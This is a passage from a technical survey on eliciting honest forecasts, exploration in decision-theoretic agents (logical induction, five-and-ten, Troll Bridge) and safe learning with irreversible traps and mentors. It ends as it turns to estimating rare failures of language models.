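An organizer can avoid choosing at random by asking an expert which option is best instead of what each option would lead to. In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues consider a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy. The company can offer one expert a percentage of the profit and always follow the expert's advice. This works for any company that wants to maximize its expected profit, because a share of the profit gives the expert the same goal.

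The company learns much less this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that the company can strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting the recommended option's expected value to the company, but nothing else about its results. Paying for accuracy about anything else would favor options that are easy to predict. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely results and another is certain to produce one particular bad result. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

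The company can learn the expected value by selling shares to the expert at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 per million dollars of profit, and the first costs $1, the second $2 and so on. An expert who expects a profit of $8 million buys until the price reaches $8, which reveals the estimate. The expert gains $28 on average. Recommending a project with an expected profit of $6 million would reduce that gain to $15.

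The company can extend the method to several experts, but it must not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit by recommending a project that will fail. If it strictly rewards honesty from everyone, it must also pay experts whose information is useless, whereas a prediction market pays nothing on average to a trader who agrees with the price. The company also gets no reliable forecasts about the options it rejects, which an action floor would have made possible.

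### Lending and other special cases

Small lenders in poor countries often have no credit records, but neighbors may know who is likely to repay. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) designs payments for neighbors' estimates that never require the lender to make a loan at random. The neighbors report without seeing each other's answers, and the lender makes a loan if the combined estimate is high enough. Each neighbor is unsure what the others will say, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the random draw.

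The main condition is that the other reports could be favorable enough to secure the loan even if one neighbor reports a zero chance of repayment. If the lender weights all reports equally and requires an average above 90 percent, it needs at least 11 neighbors, because with ten, one report of zero would limit the average to at most 90 percent. The payments are not scaled up, so a neighbor who is almost sure that the lender will refuse earns little by reporting honestly.

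This design fails when the lender can afford only some of the loans. In York and colleagues' example, two borrowers compete for one loan, and the lender averages three neighbors' reports. One neighbor thinks the first borrower has a 40 percent chance of repaying and the second has an 85 percent chance. If everyone reports honestly, the first borrower gets the loan and this neighbor expects to earn 0.07. If this neighbor instead reports zero for the first borrower, the second gets the loan and the neighbor expects to earn 0.17. A second design pays neighbors when borrowers repay and charges each neighbor for any loss their report causes, as measured by the others' estimates. It makes honesty strictly best if no neighbor's report has too much weight and the others' estimates could take any value.

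Another approach is to score experts on something the organizer will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) does this with stand-ins for each option's results, so the organizer can always take the best option. The forecasts are then useful only to the extent that the stand-ins reflect those results.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more predictors compete so that one gains only what the others lose. If they are equally well informed and honest, each expects to gain nothing whichever action the organizer takes, so none has a reason to influence the choice. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition has this effect, and it suggests using the method to get honest advice from powerful AI systems. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the outcomes they were predicting.

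## Agents that must predict the results of actions they never take

Like the organizer of a decision market, a program that chooses by comparing the expected results of its options can check only its prediction for the option it takes. A greedy gambler can get stuck on a worse option through bad luck, but a program that can reason about its own behavior can get stuck even without bad luck. Once it is sure that it will not take an action, it will never get evidence that contradicts its prediction of what the action would do.

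Much of the work on this problem concerns agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and revises them as it computes more. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. At a probability of 0.5, traders can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each day a separate process proves more theorems, and the algorithm sets new prices.

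The only condition on the prices is that no efficient trader can exploit them. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders, and it is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once a proof appeared, every further share would be guaranteed to earn 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can set prices that no efficient trader exploits, and they call any such market a logical inductor.

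A logical inductor learns patterns before it can check individual cases. For example, if distant digits of π are too hard to compute in time, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10 percent to "this digit is a 7". But most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

### Staying away from 0 and 1 without a floor

A logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on any given day. The algorithm in "Logical Induction" gives all but finitely many statements a probability of exactly zero each day. Someone could set every probability to zero on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Under Bayes' rule these zeros would be permanent, but a logical inductor can raise a probability from zero the next day.

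The theory does guarantee that, in the long run, a statement's price cannot settle at zero if the axioms can't disprove it, or at 1 if they can't prove it. The proof for zero uses a hypothetical trader with $1 who buys shares as the price falls, one for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1. Each might still turn out to be worth $1, because the axioms can't disprove the statement. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible.

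Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if the shortest description of the statement takes κ bits, its limiting probability is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant that is the same for all statements. This bound resembles the weights in a universal prior. It follows from the traders' search for profit and is not imposed as a floor.

This theorem doesn't help an agent that needs to predict the results of its own actions. The axioms determine whether "the agent takes action A on day 7" is true, and anyone can check by running the agent's program. If the agent does something else, the statement's probability should go to zero.

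### The five-and-ten problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent should take the ten, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a logical inductor that would lead it to take the five every time.

The agent uses the inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes each bill, and takes the one with the higher estimate. These estimates come from conditional contracts, which pay out only if the agent takes that bill and are otherwise void. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five, which is true, and nothing if it takes the ten, which is false. The other traders are too poor to move the price. The agent takes the five,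 so the false bet is void and the wealthy trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in every later round.

Nobody has shown that a typical logical inductor would behave like this. The example is a worst case, which researchers use because the ordinary behavior of these markets is hard to analyze. But even without a hostile trader, small errors can greatly change predictions about unlikely actions. The expected payoff from taking the ten is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of taking it. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the numerator should be 0.01, and an error of 0.005 in the numerator changes the estimate from $10 to $5 or $15.

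In this example the agent could reach the right choice by reasoning alone, since it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields $10. A reply to the 2017 post notes that a logical inductor would choose correctly if it were modified to assign probability 1 to statements as soon as they are proved. The example stands in for harder problems in which the agent can't find a proof and has to learn from experience.

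Epsilon-exploration fixes the problem in this example. If the agent takes each bill with a probability of at least e, some of the bets on the ten will settle. Suppose e is 0.01, the wealthy trader has $1 million, and it must sell 1,000 contracts per round to hold the price at zero. Each time the agent explores by taking the ten, the trader pays out $10,000, so it goes broke after about 100 payouts, or about 10,000 rounds. The price then reflects what the ten is worth, and the agent takes the ten except when exploring.

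One reader of the post proposed a less demanding repair, a prediction floor, in which extra traders keep the stated probability of every action above e, whether or not the agent ever takes it. This doesn't work because the wealthy trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the ten. The repair needs an action floor instead.

### How quickly exploration can fade

With a constant e, the agent loses reward to exploration indefinitely. If e shrinks too fast, a wealthy trader can outlast the exploration. The table compares three rates.

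| Chance of exploring on step n | Expected explorations in 1,000 steps | Expected explorations over all time | Expected explorations on steps 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 1/n | 7.5 | unlimited | 1 |
| 2^(−n) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the agent explores with probability 2^(−n) at step n, there is a 29 percent chance that it never explores. With a rate of 1/n, the loss per step from exploring falls to zero while the total number of explorations has no limit, but this rate can still fail if the most important decisions fall on steps that are powers of 2. A trader that places its false bets only on those steps faces only one exploration on average over the whole future, so it can keep the agent wrong about those decisions.

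The answer is to explore infinitely often on every set of steps that an efficient trader could pick out. There are infinitely many such sets, but they fit on a list, because each one corresponds to a computer program. The designer gives each set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On step n, the agent then explores with probability

sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n,

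where k is the position of n in X. For the powers of 2, step 8 has k = 3.

The expected number of explorations on the steps in X is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, but the overall exploration rate still falls to zero. Some finite group of sets has all but 0.001 of the weight, and each of these sets contributes an amount that shrinks to zero as k grows. The remaining sets together add at most 0.001. The same argument works for any smaller positive number. Researchers call this density-zero exploration because the share of steps spent exploring goes to zero.

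The construction is far from practical. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 1/1,000, the agent explores on the twentieth of them, step 1,048,576, with a probability of at least 1 in 20,000, compared with about 1 in a million at the plain 1/n rate. But the agent would have to face about 10⁴³⁴ powers of 2 before the expected number of explorations from this term alone reached one.

Delayed feedback caused a later difficulty. These agents explore pseudorandomly: a fixed computation decides when to explore, but the inductor can't predict the result. One can argue that exploration never stops because a trader could otherwise get rich. On the kth step of a set, the trader could sell a share in "the agent explores now" for about 1/k dollars. If the agent explored only finitely often, the trader would pay out only finitely many times, while its income would grow without limit.

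This argument can fail if the trader learns only much later whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps selling in the meantime might owe $1 on every unsettled share, so its possible losses are unlimited and it doesn't count as exploiting the market. A trader that waits for each share to settle might be able to sell only at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which brings in about $2 in total.

We can fix this by assuming that the delays are predictable enough for an efficient program to pick out steps that are far enough apart. These steps form a set with its own weight, on which the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. Selling shares only on these steps then brings in unlimited money. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar condition, called good feedback, to prove that a logical inductor's predictions are unbiased.

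### What a random action cannot teach

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely if others respond to predictions of its behavior. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take a closed box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if an accurate predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

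*Two Major Obstacles* describes a similar problem with the two bills, in which the agent also gets a large reward for being predicted to take the five. Suppose this reward is $100 times the probability the inductor assigns to the agent taking the five, and the agent explores 1 percent of the time.

| What the agent usually takes | Reward for the prediction | Total if it takes the five | Total if it takes the ten |
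|---|---|---|---|
| The five | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| The ten | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the reward is the same whichever bill the agent takes when it explores. Taking the ten pays $5 more in both rows. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and usually ends up with $11, although an agent that usually took the five would get $104.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict it and still cooperates, so defection looks profitable. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off.

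Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. The prediction is already fixed in each round, so the ten does pay $5 more, and someone who judges actions only by their effects would call the agent's estimate correct. The floor lets the agent accurately estimate the payoff of a single unexpected action, but the agent needed to estimate the payoff of taking that action habitually.

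Besides logical inductors, the problem affects agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, when rewards depend on the agent's policy, such agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning those that still look best to an agent already following them. In the example above, the policy of usually taking the five is not ratifiable. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case value, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. However, they gave the agent a model of the type of environment it was in, so it did not have to discover that a predictor was at work.

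### Exploring early and predictably

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers letting others foresee an agent's exploration. In the example with the two bills, a predictor that foresaw the agent taking the five to explore would pay the full $100, so the agent would get $105. If the agent took the ten to explore, it would get only $10, so it would learn to take the five.

An agent that explores on a simple schedule can foresee its own exploration. It knows which bill it will take in each round, so its predictions about the other bill are again unconstrained. Predictability is also a disadvantage in games. An agent that cooperates predictably in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, encourages its opponent to defect.

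The post's answer to the second problem is to explore policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the opponent cooperating. An opponent who can see this policy has a reason to cooperate. A shrewder opponent might still defect until the agent tries a more generous policy.

For the first problem, the post suggests choosing the policy with an early version of the inductor, which has had less time to compute. This version can't predict its own exploration, but other agents that compute for longer can. A later version then applies the chosen policy using its better information. The agent would thus explore while it is still uncertain about itself. The post doesn't offer a rule for deciding how early the first version should be. If it has computed too little, it will choose policies badly, and if it has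 computed too much, it may be harder for other agents to predict.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem penalizes exploration itself. An agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge and none by staying where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as random exploration or faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. *Troll Bridge* (2019), which attributes its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that an agent that reasons logically will refuse to cross.

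The argument uses Löb's theorem, which implies that if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it loses 10 points".

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of X. It then expects to lose 10 points by crossing and none by staying, so it won't choose to cross.
2. If it crosses anyway, either it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent.
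3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so X is true.
4. A proof of X would therefore make X true. The agent can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X.

Once the agent finds this proof, it never crosses by choice. The conclusion is correct only because the agent acts on it. The size of the danger makes no difference, and the agent would give up a gain of 10 points even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points on each crossing, and then find the proof and stop.

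In the original version of the problem, agents choose by looking for proofs about what each action would yield, with no random exploration. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent could prove that taking the ten yields nothing if it could prove that it won't take the ten, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take, so a consistent agent can never prove in advance that it will avoid an action. Epsilon-exploration serves the same purpose for agents that use probabilities. In each version, the troll punishes the agent for using the safeguard that keeps its reasoning about other actions sound, but removing the safeguard would allow the false proofs again.

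### Whether the test is fair

*Musings on Exploration* (2018) argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because no learner can be expected to do well when a troll punishes randomized experiments, which are an important way to learn what causes what. The post explains how to adapt the troll to most bandit algorithms. A troll could even defeat a person by blowing up the bridge whenever they cross just to see what happens. The post exempts Thompson sampling, but a reader points out that it also randomizes, so a troll could punish any crossing made when another option had a higher estimated value.

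This is a good defense of agents that learn only by trial and error. *Troll Bridge* accepts that such an agent isn't reasoning badly if it avoids a bridge that has exploded on every attempt, and an agent that starts out optimistic will cross safely from the beginning. The defense is weaker for an agent that reasons logically, because it refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even after a long record of safe crossings.

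*Musings on Exploration* nevertheless opposes forced exploration, mainly because some actions do irreversible harm. It prefers that an agent explore only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides of exploring. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) also favors this approach and suggests a way to avoid the troll argument. The agent would keep its estimates of what each action would cause separate from its conditional probabilities. Experience would bring the two into line, since a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference. But a proof of X would not automatically lower the agent's estimate for crossing, so Step 1 of the argument would fail. The post doesn't construct an agent that works this way.

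Another way to avoid the problem is to limit how much each trader in a logical inductor can bet. The agent might then fail to believe X even after seeing a proof, which also blocks the first step. The 2021 post calls this unprincipled because it makes the agent's beliefs worse in general to improve one decision.

### Testing only what promises more

An agent can also avoid the five-and-ten trap without taking random actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward between 0 and 1. The agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two requirements:

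- In the long run, its estimates may not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. An agent that always takes the five and expects 0.5 must eventually test the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1". Each test yields 1, as predicted, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. Its estimate must therefore rise to 1, and the first requirement then forces it to take the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. No trader can prevent this by making false claims about the ten, because a low prediction gives the agent no reason to ignore a higher one.

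The method also handles problems in which an option's payoff depends on whether the agent chooses it. In one of the paper's examples, the first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would face a contradiction, because knowing that it would choose one option would give it a reason to choose the other. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' rule, the agent learns to take the first option. It tests a hypothesis that predicts 1 from the second option by choosing that option, which then pays 0, so it may reject the hypothesis. The agent doesn't need to know what the second option would have paid in the rounds when it chose the first.

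*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) proposes another rule that doesn't require exploration, for logical inductors. The rule can fail over a series of choices. An agent that follows the most optimistic model may keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because some model always predicts that the next press will turn out better.

Oesterheld and colleagues' tests are more selective than a probability floor, since the agent need not try an action unless some hypothesis recommends it and promises a high reward. The tests can also become rarer over time, so that the average loss from them falls to zero. But any efficient hypothesis that keeps promising too much is still tested infinitely often, however bad its recommendations are. The theory can allow this because a bad choice loses at most 1 unit of reward and the agent is judged on each decision separately, ignoring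 the choice's effect on later decisions.

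## Exploration when one mistake cannot be undone

A learner can safely keep testing doubtful options only if each bad result does limited harm. A trap is an action whose harm can never be undone, such as a drug dose that kills the patient. A learner may have no way to tell whether an action is a trap before trying it.

### Why no schedule is both safe and thorough

Suppose a learner tries an unfamiliar action with probability p₁ in step 1, p₂ in step 2 and so on, independently in each step. Let S be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of tries.

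If the action is a trap, the chance of avoiding it for N steps is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)). If S, the sum of the probabilities over all steps, is infinite, the chance of avoiding the trap falls to zero as N grows.

The learner needs an unlimited number of tries to learn a safe action's average reward exactly. If S is finite, the learner is certain to stop trying the action at some point, and its estimate then stops improving. S must therefore be infinite for the learner to learn the value of every action, but finite for it to have any chance of never taking a fatal one.

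| Chance of trying the action in step n | Survives 1,000 steps if it is a trap | Survives 10,000 steps | Survives forever | Expected tries over all time if it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | 0 | unlimited |
| 1/n, from step 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 | unlimited |
| 1/n², from step 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.64 |

Lowering a fixed floor only delays the disaster. At one in a million per step, the chance of surviving a million steps is again 37 percent. Density-zero exploration, which becomes rarer over time but never stops, has the same problem as the 1/n schedule.

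Settling for a rough estimate doesn't help either. A schedule with a 99 percent chance of never taking the action if it is a trap also has a 99 percent chance of never taking it if it is safe. The learner can avoid this conflict only by using information that doesn't come from taking the action.

Most theories of learning assume that there are no traps, either because the learner can always get back to where it was or because someone resets the environment after each attempt. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if traps are possible, no algorithm can guarantee without further assumptions that its regret per step falls to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low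 reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the conflict also arises when exploration is not random. In their setting, an agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The environment can follow any probabilistic rule that a computer can calculate, and it never restarts.

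An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This requirement is fairly weak. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means, roughly, that the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call an agent without access to it "incapacitated", because a real-world agent would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

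The proof uses an imaginary reward:

1. Suppose the agent has repeated opportunities to carry out some plan but does so only five times.
2. Imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that a sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments.
3. In the imaginary environment, the agent keeps passing up a much better option, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.
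4. If the plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero.

The theorem applies to Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more. A slightly weaker version applies to a form of Thompson sampling. Neither agent has a fixed probability floor.

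The theorem doesn't establish when the destruction will happen, so it may come too late to matter to a short-lived agent. It also doesn't apply to agents with weaker goals, such as maximizing expected reward given their current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 at every step from then on. The agent believes there is a 25 percent chance that the second action gives 1 from the start and a 50 percent chance that it never will. It values each step's reward 10 percent less than the previous step's.

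Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875 per step, with later steps discounted. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. This leaves about a 1 percent chance that it misses the better action forever.

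### A fear that no evidence can remove

An agent that stops exploring may also avoid a harmless action forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any rule, such as "never leave this room".

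The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule and then gives zero reward forever. It gives a weight of ε/2 to an ordinary universal mixture of environments. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the agent's probability for the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91 percent sure that it will be punished for leaving the room. Leaving is then worth at most 0.091, because rewards cannot exceed 1. If the agent expects 0.2 per step from staying, it will stay forever, even if leaving would actually yield a reward of 1.

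This prior obeys Cromwell's rule because it gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer can simulate. That isn't enough to correct the agent's fear when its own choices determine what evidence it sees. Leaving the room once would remove the fear, and Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. But an agent that tests every such fear will also test the justified ones. Their result shows that bad universal priors exist, but it doesn't show that a typical one would cause this behavior.

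### Exploring only when the information is worth the risk

*Musings on Exploration*, which favors exploring only when the information is worth the risk, argues that an agent can usually identify traps from evidence gathered elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests and computer models show what a full arsenal would do. Similarly, if a giant particle accelerator could destroy the universe, experiments at lower energies should reveal the physical laws responsible.

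A false fear can survive safe testing only if it predicts the same results as the truth in every safe test. It would need a special law that applies only to one action. A universal prior gives less probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe, so a law that adds 20 bits lowers the probability by a factor of about a million.

The penalty can fail if the stakes are high enough. Even if the odds against the imagined loss are a million to one, the agent will still avoid the action if that loss is more than a million times the gain. The penalty also fails with the dogmatic prior, because the prior's designer chooses a programming language in which the punishing environment has a short description.

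A commenter replies that the argument about evidence is "not quite true", because an agent's prior includes simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical moment and then turn manipulative, so earlier evidence can't expose them. The commenter also imagines a case where humanity could escape the end of the universe only by deliberately triggering vacuum collapse, and the only experiments that could show whether this is safe might cause an uncontrolled collapse. No evidence from elsewhere would be available in that case.

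The reply adds that what counts as a trap depends on how an agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and action B with probability 50 percent, and each otherwise leads to hell. An agent that treats these outcomes as random events in a known world should choose A, but if it treats each combination of outcomes as a separate hypothesis about the world, either action could be a trap. The reply concludes that designers can't realistically expect an agent to handle all traps, but can aim for one that acts optimally given the designers' beliefs. The safety of such an agent depends on how accurate those beliefs are, and calculating its best policy exactly is usually infeasible.

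### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn a fear that evidence can't remove into a safeguard. Their agent has many models of the world and can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action for it. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects its most probable models until their total probability exceeds a set level β, such as 95 percent.
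2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. It follows that policy, unless the worst-case reward is zero or the mentor seems likely to do much better. In those cases it asks the mentor.

Consider an event that has never happened. One of the agent's models matches the real world except that all rewards stop once the event happens. As in the dogmatic prior, experience cannot separate this model from the truth until the event happens. If the model is among those selected, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

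1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the model's prior probability. If w is 1 in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β to be 1 in 100 million. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The agent avoids events that have never happened, whether good or bad. The mentor can correct the avoidance of a good one by causing it. If rewards continue afterward, the agent discards the false model. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

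The safety guarantee assumes that the agent's models include the true world, that the agent can model the event within its computational limits, and that the mentor avoids disasters. It also requires calculations that are feasible only with very simple sets of models.

### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor who knows what is dangerous can provide the exploration that an agent cannot safely do itself. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's agent eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some probability of taking the best one. Only the good actions need a nonzero probability of being chosen by the mentor, so the agent can learn what it needs without being led into a trap. However, Kosoy assumes a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states.

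Cohen and colleagues tested an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to ask its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. It moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked in about 7 percent of steps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behavior, but it could still enter a trap if it predicted wrongly while acting on its own.

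### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) derive limits on an agent's risk of catastrophe and on the number of questions it asks a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts on its own or asks the mentor and follows the advice. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's advice.

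The goal is for total regret to fall to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. A falling average risk would not be enough. If the risk in each round is 1/√T, then with 10,000 rounds each one carries a 1 percent risk, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Specifically, they assume the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray should also be useful for a 3.1-millimeter spot.

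This assumption alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, it may require different actions in thousands of small regions of the input space. An agent that rarely asks the mentor must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

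In outline, the algorithm works as follows in each round:

1. With probability p, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently. This resembles weighting experts by their record.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it recommends.
3. Take that action if the mentor has already chosen it for a sufficiently similar input. If not, ask the mentor and remember the answer.

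Asking the mentor at random limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. The random questions put an action floor on asking for help instead of on trying something dangerous. With the recommended settings, the agent asks at random with probability p = T^(−1/(4n+2)), which is 10 percent for a million rounds (T) and one number per input (n = 1).

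Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is at most roughly T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the agent asks roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question fall slowly to zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents whose actions affect later situations and that must also earn reward. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each runs separately from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap, everything the mentor goes on to earn counts against it. Regret and the number of questions are both about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows how often each method asks over a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

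| Numbers describing each input | Rounds with a question, 2024 method | Rounds with a question, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Ten numbers are far too few to describe what a self-driving car sees, so these bounds offer little practical reassurance. They also require the agent to measure similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

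### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always gives a reward of zero. The agent can also follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to work for one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss.

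The algorithm does nothing when an input is farther than about ln T from the familiar input. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and acts in each cube until the evidence shows that acting there loses reward on average. A single action within the region can lose at most about L × ln T, or 14L for a million rounds.

If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the regret per round falls to zero as T grows. But Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is at a distance of T. One test could then lose about LT, while doing nothing could miss a reward of 1 in every round.

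The method depends on inaction being safe, which may not be true for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. A true trap would also leave no later rounds in which to recover, but Liaw and Plaut note that no loss in their model is strictly permanent, because enough later rounds could make up for it.

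## Estimating failures of language models too rare to sample

A developer can look for a language model's worst mistakes before release, when they do no lasting harm because nobody acts on the output. But a mistake too rare to show up in any test of practical size can still happen often once the model is in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

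*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn at random from a given distribution. Counting such outputs over n random inputs works if the probability is well above 1/n, but if it is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero.

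### Why a count of zero is uninformative

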